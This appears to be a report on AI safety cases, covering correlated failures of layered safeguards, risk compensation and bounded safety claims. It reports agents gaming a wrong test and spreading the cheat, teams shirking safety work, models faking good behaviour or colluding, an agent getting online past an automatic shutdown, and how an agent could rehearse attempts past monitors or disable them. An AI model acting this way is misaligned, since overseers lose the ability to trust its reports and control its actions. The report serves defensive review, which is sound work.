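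Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the programs' answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

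Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities failed on the same tests, so the shared failures didn't simply come from one teacher or one classroom.

Some mistakes came from the problem itself. A program can check whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle they form, which must be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson found no ambiguity in the specification that explained the shared faults.

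Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment covered only one small problem, and the original paper says that the result doesn't make the method useless. But the burden of proof is on whoever claims that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish this independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

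AI has made the experiment easy to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five AI coding systems running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. In a run of a million tests, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

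Voting still gave a worthwhile threefold improvement for very little money. In a million tests, a single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three failed 131 times, and 68% of the possible groups never failed. But if the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once, so a safety case that multiplied the failure rates would have underestimated the risk by a factor of more than a hundred.

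### Training methods with overlapping weaknesses

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask the same question about methods for making AI systems behave safely. If ten methods each fail with probability 0.1, all ten fail together with probability 1 in 10 billion if they are independent, but with probability 0.1 if they always fail under the same conditions. They compare seven methods:

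- human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the highly rated ones
- AI feedback, in which another model does the rating, using written principles
- weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model
- debate, in which two models argue in front of a human judge
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems and trains a stronger system on the combined results
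- representation engineering, in which developers find and alter patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty
- Scientist AI, the design without goals described earlier

The table gives their verdicts, leaving out those they call unclear.

| Condition | Methods that may fail |
|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI |
| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
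| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
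| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap and fit easily into how companies already train models, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. Dung and Mai suggest more work on combining debate with representation engineering, which share only the weakness in the last row of the table.

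These are judgements rather than measurements, and the paper is not quite consistent. For example, its text also counts deception and collusion against iterated amplification, but its table doesn't. Two methods may also share a weakness without always failing together. The comparison covers only training and design, not monitoring or restricted access. It is most useful as a model for developers comparing their own safeguards.

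A capable opponent can make unrelated defences fail together by searching for an action that all of them miss. If two independent monitors each miss 1% of harmful actions, a single attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past both, but an agent that can privately rehearse 10,000 different attempts has a 63% chance of finding one that works. If it can't rehearse, and the company stops it at the first alarm, its chance stays at 1 in 10,000.

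Comparing the safeguards' weaknesses is still useful despite this objection, because an opponent's job is even easier if one trick defeats every layer. But a low β measured from accidents is no more reassuring against an opponent than a record of few laboratory leaks. A reviewer also needs to know whether the system can practise against copies of its safeguards and what happens after a failed attempt.

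### When an extra layer makes things worse

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that an extra layer can do harm, whereas the extra layers discussed so far were at worst useless. He was writing about proposals to hire more guards for American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001. He says redundancy can backfire in three ways: an extra part can cause a shared failure, people can shirk because they expect others to do the work, and people can take more risks because they feel protected. The next section covers the third, which Sagan calls overcompensation.

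Sagan uses aircraft engines to explain shared failures, in a passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy*. An extra engine can keep the aircraft flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy the others. He assumes, for illustration, that 40% of engine failures disable every engine. If each engine also has a 1% chance of failing on a flight, the chance of losing all power is 1% with one engine, 0.8% with two and 1.2% with three, so the aircraft is less safe with three engines than with one.

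A safeguard can itself be a source of harm. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. An AI monitor with access to everything the agent does poses a similar risk, because anyone who takes control of the monitor gets that access.

In Sagan's model of shirking, one guard alone stops 75% of attacks, and each extra guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective. Two guards together stop 84% of attacks, four stop 76% and six stop none. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, shows how much this result depends on the assumed form of the decline. If each extra guard instead reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value, five guards stop about 92% of attacks, and the total never falls to zero.

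Bunn adds that a larger force can watch itself, for example by never leaving one guard alone in a critical place. This is a good reply, but no public data showed which curve was right. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a guard force in *How a System Backfires* and found that insiders could make extra hiring counterproductive, while shirking mostly wasted effort and made the insider problem worse. But the simulation also relies on assumed numbers. Bunn suggested measuring the effect in exercises, which is much easier to do with AI agents than with guards.

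### Cheating and shirking among AI agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how much one agent's misbehaviour changes another's. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade getting around the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code just to pass the wrong test. The 17 experiments used about 20,000 agents, four-fifths of which ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

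Working alone, 7% of the agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of the code their teammates had submitted. When the record included a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. If the agents were independent, the rate would be the same in both cases.

Code review didn't stop the cheating from spreading, because other agents learned how to cheat from rejected code that stayed in the record. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the rejected code cheated (34%).

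Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced the cheating rate three rounds after the first cheat from 30% to 12%. But the timing of warnings mattered in a separate experiment, where 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unmarked cheat and 82% did so if the record already marked the cheat as accepted.

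These experiments involve only one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the wrong test every time. The habit also did not always last. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents that had seen no cheat. A developer might therefore limit the spread by restarting agents between tasks.

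*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examines shirking by comparing one agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between the two requirements.

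The teams' software missed more cases than the single agent's. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share it caught was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of one agent, or even from the same team's behaviour on another task.

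The transcripts suggest that the gap arose because the teams tested the finished software on real data less often, discovered less of the harm as a result, and were less likely to fix what they did discover. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. The link was much weaker for news recommendations, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

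Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when Srinivasan and colleagues told the reviewers to look for safety problems. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, and one agent, the safety lead, was responsible for meeting them and had authority to change any file. The study covers only Claude models, so other companies' models may respond differently. A safety case that uses this remedy should count the safety lead as one layer, however many agents are on the team.

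### A procedure for reviewers

A reviewer can look for shared causes before anyone has failure data. The first step is to write down what each safeguard needs in order to work. For the company agent in the earlier examples, the result might look like this:

| Safeguard | Model | Data | Credentials | Staff | Assumption about the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Same as the agent's | Log written by the agent | Administrator account | Duty engineer | It shows in the log |
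| Human approval | None | Summary written by the agent | Employee login | Duty engineer | A reader would recognise it |
| Backups | None | Copies of files | Administrator account | Duty engineer | Someone notices within 30 days |
| Payment limit | None | Bank's records | Bank's own system | Bank's staff | It consists of payments |

Next, the reviewer looks for entries that appear more than once and asks what would happen if each failed. If the duty engineer is asleep, three of the four safeguards stop working. If the agent misdescribes its work, even by mistake, both the monitor and the person approving the work may miss the harm. The payment limit is the only safeguard that shares no entries with the others, but it doesn't protect files from deletion.

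The company can easily fix some of this by recording the agent's actions outside the agent's control and adding a second engineer. Running the monitor on another company's model may also help, but Ron and colleagues found identical failures in programs from different companies' models. A reviewer should therefore ask how often the monitor misses the agent's mistakes, not just whether the two models have different makers.

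The reviewer should then ask whether the system can alter its own safeguards. In the example, an agent that obtained the administrator account could switch off the monitor and delete the backups. A coding agent whose ordinary work includes maintaining the monitor's software may not need to break in. The company should list everything the agent can change, directly or by getting a person to approve it, and have testers try to disable each safeguard from the agent's position.

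Safeguards that sit idle need regular drills, because they may already be broken. Downer describes a reserve part in the Boeing 737's rudder control that was used so rarely that it could fail unnoticed, leaving the aircraft one failure away from disaster. OpenAI's automatic shutdown likewise failed when an agent got online in September 2026. Some drills should remove a resource that several safeguards share, for example by locking the administrator account, to find out which safeguards still work.

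Finally, the reviewer decides how much credit to give the safeguards, counting only those that act on the harm in question. The payment limit, for example, does not count against a leak. If three relevant safeguards each fail once in 1,000 demands and nobody has evidence about how often they fail together, the reviewer can credit them with a combined failure rate of one in 1,000, not one in a billion.

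## Counting the extra risk people take once safeguards are in place

Safeguards can reduce risk less than expected even when none of them fails, because people who feel protected may take more risk. This is called risk compensation. Sagan calls it overcompensation and applies the idea to organisations as well as individuals; a better-protected plant, for example, may increase production. He cites research on child-proof aspirin caps, which found that more children were poisoned after the caps were introduced because parents became careless about where they left the bottle. Anyone who writes a safety case assuming that people will behave as they did before the safeguard may therefore overestimate its benefit.

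### Seat belts

In the mid to late 1960s the US government began to require seat belts for all occupants, padded instrument panels, dual braking systems and energy-absorbing steering columns, as Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* recounts. The economist Sam Peltzman asked how many people would have died on the roads without these rules. In Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls that his research assistant compared an estimate of this with the actual death rate and couldn't find any benefit. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) attributed this to drivers taking more risks because the rules had made accidents less harmful to them.

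Suppose seat belts make a crash 20% less likely to kill the people in the car. If drivers then crash 25% more often, just as many occupants die as before (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Seat belts don't protect pedestrians, so 25% more of them die.

Other researchers soon disputed the result. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed to several studies in which belts and safer designs had substantially reduced occupant deaths. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, ran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no compensation. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation, but the engineering benefits far outweighed it. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, thought the effect was large enough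 to matter, though their estimate was imprecise.

One reason for the disagreement is that most of these studies used national or state totals, in which riskier driving is hard to separate from everything else that changes on the roads. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, had better data, which recorded how many people wore belts in each US jurisdiction from 1983 to 1997. They looked for compensation in the deaths of people outside the car, whom belts can't protect, and found no significant sign of it. Belts did save lives, though far fewer than the government's road safety agency had estimated. That shortfall needn't mean compensation, since the most dangerous drivers may be the last to buckle up. Anderson and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2023 with data up to 2019. FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*,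 an entry in an atlas of replications, reports their finding that laws letting police stop a driver merely for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9% fewer occupant deaths.

So the compensation is probably small for seat belts, but it may be larger for other safeguards. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) followed individual drivers instead of totals and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on their collisions or injuries, which suggests that drivers used the extra safety to travel faster. Racing drivers seem to have done the same. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that the safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

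James Hedlund, a road safety researcher, reviewed this literature in *Risky Business* (2000) and suggested four questions that help to predict how much extra risk people will take: whether they know the safeguard is there, whether it affects them, whether they have a reason to change their behaviour, and whether they are free to change it. For a racing driver, the answer to all four is yes. Commuters stuck behind a lorry know about their seat belt but can gain little by taking more risk. AI developers look more like the racing driver, because they know exactly which safeguards they have added and have rivals to beat.

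### Levees

The American geographer Gilbert White described a slower form of compensation in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945). A levee, or flood bank, stops the small floods that used to keep people aware of the risk. People then build on the protected land, and a flood that overtops the levee does far more damage than it would have done before they built there.

Suppose a flood plain has 100 houses, all of which flood once in 20 years, for an average of five flooded houses a year. A levee that fails only once in 200 years cuts the average to half a house. If builders then add 900 houses behind it, the average returns to five a year, but each flood now hits 1,000 houses at once. Ten times as many houses are also exposed to tornadoes, which the levee does nothing to stop.

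Planners sometimes want this growth. After a hurricane in 1965, the government planned levees for New Orleans. Raymond Burby, who studied land use and disasters, wrote in 2006 that new development on the protected land made up 79% of the benefits planners claimed for the project. Hurricane Katrina flooded much of that land in 2005.

### The break-even point for AI

The company agent from the earlier examples does 20,000 tasks a day and causes two harmful events. Suppose a new safeguard prevents 80% of them, leaving 0.4 a day. The company is pleased and gives the agent four times as much work, which brings the figure to 1.6. At five times the work it is back to two. In general, if a safeguard removes a share s of the risk per use, total risk falls only while use grows by less than a factor of

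1 / (1 − s)

which is 5 for a safeguard that removes 80%.

But this is the break-even point only for the hazard that the safeguard acts on. For a hazard it doesn't touch, four times the work means four times the risk. Let w be the share of the original risk that comes from hazards the safeguard does act on, and m the growth in use. Then

total risk after / total risk before = m × (1 − w × s)

| Share of the original risk that the safeguard acts on | Total risk after a fourfold expansion | Growth at which total risk is unchanged |
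|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.8 times | 5-fold |
| 90% | 1.1 times | 3.6-fold |
| 50% | 2.4 times | 1.7-fold |
| 0% | 4 times | No growth |

Nobody knows w, because part of the original risk comes from unidentified hazards. A developer who assumes that the safeguard acts on all of the risk will always get the most favourable row. If even a tenth of the risk is unaffected by the safeguard, a fourfold expansion that seemed to cut risk by 20% raises it by 12% instead.

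A safety case has to show that the system is safe enough at the scale at which people will use it, so it must count all growth in use, including growth that would have happened without the safeguard. When judging whether the safeguard was worth adding, though, it is unfair to blame it for growth that would have happened anyway.

General safeguards do better in this calculation only if they reduce unidentified hazards, which some do. A limit on the total, such as the agent's daily payment cap, also still works as use grows. The danger is that a company that quadruples the agent's work will quadruple the cap too.

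### Safeguards as a condition for release

Under AI developers' frameworks, a developer may still deploy a model that crosses a capability threshold once the required safeguards are in place. This is sensible for the hazard that the threshold describes, but for other hazards it means that many more people use a stronger model with about the same protection as before.

Claude Fable 5 is a recent example. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said it hoped to offer such abilities to everyone after developing strong enough safeguards against misuse. By June, it considered the safeguards robust enough for a general release. In Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, said the company released the model then because it felt more confident in its guardrails.

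Those guardrails cover specific areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic tuned them cautiously enough that they block some harmless requests, yet they activate in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In the rest, users get the full model. If the model has a harmful tendency that nobody has noticed, the release exposed the general public to it, rather than just a few hundred organisations.

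Collman and colleagues' complaint that the published frameworks largely lack any provision for undetected hazards applies here, though they directed it at the frameworks and not at this release. Anthropic could reasonably answer that most people using Fable 5 would otherwise have used its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8. The extra risk from an unidentified hazard is then the difference in risk per session between the two models, multiplied by the number of sessions, plus any risk from new use. That could be small, but it could also be large, since people give a stronger model longer and more important work.

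### Giving agents more autonomy

Evidence about users points the same way, with complications. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent, which at the time asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had switched from checking every step to watching and stepping in, so fewer approvals didn't mean they had stopped paying attention. Users who reached 750 sessions may also have been more trusting or more skilled from the start.

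In August 2026 Anthropic went further and made "auto mode" the default on several plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks those it considers dangerous, instead of asking the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The share of testers who refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

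The testers therefore missed 910 commands and the check missed 116, a ratio of 7.8. By the break-even reasoning, auto mode lets fewer of these commands through unless it leads agents to attempt more than 7.8 times as many. Anthropic reports that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. If dangerous commands rise in proportion, the number getting through still falls by 84%, so compensation hardly matters for this hazard.

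The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic sells the product. But real users approve 97% of permission requests, so people probably do click without reading. The experiment is much weaker evidence about unidentified hazards, because every command in it was of a kind already recognised as dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. A harm that a person would recognise but the check doesn't may therefore continue about nine times as long before anyone looks.

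Critics of agents in general think developers are partly to blame for poor human review. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that developers design agents in ways that impede oversight, and that long use of automation erodes the skills an overseer needs. They want developers to treat the overseer's needs as equal in importance to the agent's capability. On this view, the testers' 13.6% is a reason to design better reviews, and replacing the reviewer will make the remaining human checks even worse.

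A small experiment supports part of their worry. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals used the same agent on the same data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often chose to check the agent's work even if it meant finishing less.

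People don't give agents the same freedom on every task. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students gave a general-purpose agent wide freedom to find files and compare options, but nearly all wanted to confirm an email before it was sent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) likewise found that how closely software practitioners monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, time and fatigue. This caution protects well against harms people can picture. But an unidentified hazard doesn't make a task feel risky, so users will tend to give the agent the most freedom where nobody has thought of the danger.

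### Competing developers

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe used a mathematical model to study how developers take more risk when safety improves. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the model. In this model, a developer can get more performance by accepting more risk of disaster, and a safety breakthrough makes a system of any given performance safer. Competing developers may respond to a breakthrough by building higher-performance systems, which can cancel the whole safety gain.

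A simpler calculation shows how. Two firms compete for a prize. Each firm's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance, and a winner with performance p has a probability p/k of a disaster that destroys the prize. A larger k means better safety technology. Firm 1 chooses p₁ to maximise

p₁/(p₁ + p₂) × (1 − p₁/k)

and firm 2 does the same. Both end up choosing p = k/3, so the probability of disaster is one in three whatever k is. Now suppose that no firm can reach a performance above 4, however much risk it takes.

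| Safety technology, k | Performance each firm chooses | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 6 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 12 | 4 | 1/3 |
| 24 | 4 | 1/6 |

The first two doublings of safety do not reduce the risk, and the third halves it because the firms cannot raise performance any further. Trager and colleagues call this limit the performance boundary. Oddly, safety research helps most reliably when developers care so little about safety that they are already at the boundary. If they are somewhat careful, a small breakthrough may just make them less careful.

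In the model, safety research can raise total risk, but only if the improvement works at every level of performance and one particular formula determines who wins the contest. Modeling Cooperation calls this "highly unlikely to apply in practice". The model also assumes that safety research doesn't push out the performance boundary. That assumption is doubtful for AI, because techniques that make a model follow instructions better also make it more useful. If the boundary does move, competitors again offset some of the safety gain by taking more risk.

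Compensation is more likely when developers don't bear the harm they cause to others. In the two-firm example, a firm that has a disaster loses only the prize. If it also had to pay damages worth nine times the prize, both firms would choose a tenth as much performance, and the risk would drop from one in three to one in thirty. By contrast, improving safety technology up to the boundary doesn't reduce the risk.

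In related models, half-measures can backfire in other ways. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidising a developer much more safety-conscious than its rivals often improves safety, but subsidising one only somewhat more safety-conscious can often do harm. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed as more firms join the race. None of these models estimates how much extra risk real developers take once safeguards are in place, so they are more useful for identifying conditions to check than for predicting the size of the effect.

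*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) studies a company that builds a general AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. A weak safety standard imposed only on the specialist can make the product less safe than no standard at all, presumably because the company leaves the safety work to the specialist. In the paper's analysis, adequate standards for both commit each to its share of the work and make the product safer and more capable than it would be without regulation.

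## Writing the claim about unidentified hazards and reviewing it

After checking the safeguards for shared causes of failure and allowing for growth in use, a developer still has to write down what the safeguards achieve. This claim goes into the safety case beside the list of hazards, and it has to be specific enough that a reviewer could show it to be false if it were.

### What the standards and the EU Code require

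None of the main safety standards allows general safeguards to replace the list of identified hazards. ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery, requires every risk assessment to identify reasonably foreseeable hazards systematically. ISO 14971 does the same for medical devices. The abstract of its American edition, AAMI's *Medical devices—Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), describes a process for manufacturers "to identify the hazards associated with medical devices", estimate and control the risks, and monitor the controls.

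IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that perform safety functions. It requires a hazard analysis before engineers set a safety integrity level, which specifies how reliable a safety function must be. Feakins and colleagues describe the same order, in which a risk assessment determines the target level.

These duties extend only to what people can foresee. The relevant step in an earlier edition of ISO 14971 was titled "Identification of known or foreseeable hazards" (ISO, 2000). A manufacturer can therefore comply fully and still miss a hazard that nobody could have foreseen. General safeguards, used in addition to the list of identified hazards, can help with such a hazard.

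Developers who sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* commit to "identifying the systemic risks stemming from the model". They must compile a list of possible risks, taking account of incidents and near misses, and write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. They mitigate the risks only in the last of four steps, after identifying them, analysing them and judging whether they are acceptable. The Code gives staged access as an example of a mitigation.

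Two of the Code's requirements could cover hazards that nobody has listed. Signatories must include open-ended testing that looks for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". They must also judge whether the "overall systemic risk" is acceptable, as well as each identified risk. The Code does not specify whether the overall risk includes unlisted hazards, but a claim about them would fit naturally in that judgment.

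A developer needs the list however strong its containment is, because the commitment to identify risks has no exception for containment. The Code's recitals welcome alternative means that demonstrably give equal or better safety, but a developer can't demonstrate that for a risk nobody has described.

The Code applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, so it does not cover a company that only runs an agent on someone else's model. The European Commission says the model's developer has to consider the model's use in agents. The company still needs its own hazard list, because the developer doesn't know which files and accounts the agent can reach.

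### How developers' frameworks scored

Developers have promised very little searching for risks beyond those they already know. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

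Every company scored between 0 and 10% on finding unknown risks. A score of 10% means that the framework barely mentions the subject. Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA indicated that it might test for "emerging risks", but no company committed to a process for finding them. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54% overall, but at most 10% on this one.

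The scores measure companies' documents, not their practice. For example, Stelling and colleagues did not count open-ended red-teaming that Anthropic had described in 2022. They also scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since rewritten. Their employer, SaferAI, helped to write G42's framework, which came third. A company could also score zero on searching for unknown risks while its safeguards limited the harm from them quite well. Companies that want to do better can work from a sample framework offered by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The framework has sections on exploratory evaluation and open-ended red-teaming.

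### A claim for the company agent

Suppose the company whose agent does 20,000 tasks a day writes in its safety case that "all unidentified hazards are covered". This is false if taken literally, because a payment limit does nothing against a leak, and if taken loosely it means only that the company has some safeguards. The claim also includes no quantity, so nobody can tell what result would prove it wrong.

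*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between strong claims that deserve little confidence and weaker claims that deserve more. A developer can make the strong claim that a system poses no cyber risk, or the weaker claim that the probability of harm above a stated amount is below a stated percentage. Even the weaker claim is hard to support for unidentified hazards, because nobody knows the probability. The developer can more easily defend a limit on the amount of harm.

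The earlier limit of $30,000 was based on a cap of $5,000 in any 24 hours and assumed that the company would stop the agent after 5.1 days, including four days to notice the fault. An unidentified fault might take months to notice. Instead of guessing how long that will take, the company can have the bank block the agent's account on a timer every six days and reopen it only after the finance staff have compared each payment with the supplier's own records. Six days at $5,000 is still $30,000, and the payments stop even if nobody has noticed a problem.

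The full claim could then read:

> From 1 January to 31 March 2027, the agent will pay out no more than $30,000 between one check of its account and the next, and no more than $450,000 in total, whatever goes wrong. This holds while the agent does at most 20,000 tasks a day, can spend money only through this account, and cannot change the bank's controls. The bank must refuse any payment that would take the total above $5,000 in any 24 hours, and must block the account after six days until the finance staff have checked it. The claim does not cover any other harm, including leaked data, damaged files, bad advice that people follow, orders that commit the company to pay later, and fines or other losses that result from a payment. The company will withdraw the claim and stop the agent if a payment exceeds the limit, if the agent gains another way to spend money, if the bank reopens the account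 without a check, or if anyone finds a wrong payment that the finance staff missed in a check.

The claim includes the larger figure because the checks may fail. If the finance staff approve every wrong payment, the agent can pay out $5,000 a day for all 90 days, or $450,000 in total. This is far more than the $60,000 the company can bear to lose. A reviewer who saw only the $30,000 figure would not realise how much depends on the finance staff.

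The claim limits what the agent pays out, but not what the company could lose. For example, a $100 payment to an organisation under sanctions could bring a fine far above $30,000. The limit on tasks isn't needed for the arithmetic, but it forces a new review if the company gives the agent more work.

The checks also take staff time. If the average payment is $50, the staff may have to check 600 payments every six days, which is 20 hours of work at two minutes each.

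Each exclusion needs its own limit, or someone must decide to accept the risk. For example, if the agent can read the records of at most 500 customers a day, it can leak the records of at most 3,000 customers in six days. That limits the number of people affected but not the harm to each person. Nobody has a comparable way to measure bad advice, so the safety case should record it as an open risk, and the risk owner should decide whether to accept it.

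### How sure the conditions have to be

Barrett and colleagues show how quickly doubts about the parts of an argument add up, using part of the cyber safety case template by Goemans and colleagues. In that part, the developer claims that it would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. The argument has seven components, and Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each (0.993⁷ is about 0.95).

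In one illustration, the claim that monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day has a probability of 60%, and two other supporting claims have probabilities of 90% and 80%. Multiplying these gives a 43% probability that all three are true, but this assumes that the claims are independent. Adding the probabilities that each claim is false gives 40% + 10% + 20% = 70%, so the probability that all three are true is at least 30%, however the claims are related.

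The payment claim depends on five conditions besides the number of tasks: there is only one account, the agent can't change the bank's controls, the daily limit works, the six-day block works, and the staff carry out the checks. With a 1% doubt about each condition, the total doubt is at most 5%. The reviewer doesn't need a beta factor to calculate that limit, but someone still has to justify each 1%.

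### Searching for defeaters

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) recommend safety cases in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, but acknowledge critics' complaint that there is no robust evidence that they are an effective way of regulating. They also warn that a safety case can become a paper exercise, a danger that investigators highlighted after the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006.

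Reviewers can reduce this danger by looking for defeaters, which are reasons why an argument might be false. Barrett and colleagues compare the process to a trial, in which the developers make the strongest case they can and challengers try to refute it. The first challengers are colleagues from outside the team, followed by people from outside the company. The team can prepare by imagining that the claim has already failed and asking why it most likely did. Barrett and colleagues cite a case in which outside reviewers found that a missile defence system was vulnerable to an accidental launch.

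If a defeater proves correct or remains unresolved, the claim it affects and every claim that rests on it count as unsupported.

Barrett and colleagues also provide a checklist of defeaters for frontier AI. The table applies its three items on completeness to the payment claim.

| Checklist item | What the reviewer asks | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Interdependencies with other systems | Can surrounding systems create a risk? | The purchasing system automatically pays the agent's orders from another account |
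| Unforeseen ripple effects | Can a local improvement cause harm elsewhere? | The agent reaches its daily limit by noon and an urgent bill goes unpaid |
| Safety case interaction | Do the assumptions of separate safety cases fit together? | The safety case for another agent counts on the same finance staff at the same hours |

Some of the other items are easy to satisfy without reducing any risk. One is whether the developer has acknowledged that some risks are inherently unpredictable. A developer can satisfy it by answering yes and describing a monitoring plan, without changing anything else.

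A better item is whether each step follows logically. The example answer adds a "completeness claim" wherever the argument depends on someone having identified all the relevant cases. The payment claim, for instance, depends on the company knowing all the ways the agent can spend money. A reviewer can test that by going through the agent's logins, tools and accounts, which is a much shorter job than listing everything that could go wrong with 20,000 tasks a day.

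Barrett and colleagues point out a circular problem with relying on monitoring. A developer who can't foresee a new kind of attack may promise to watch for one, but then has to assess the risk that the monitor will miss it, which requires knowledge of the attack. They suggest emphasizing resilience more. The six-day block is a small example, because it takes effect even if the monitoring misses everything.

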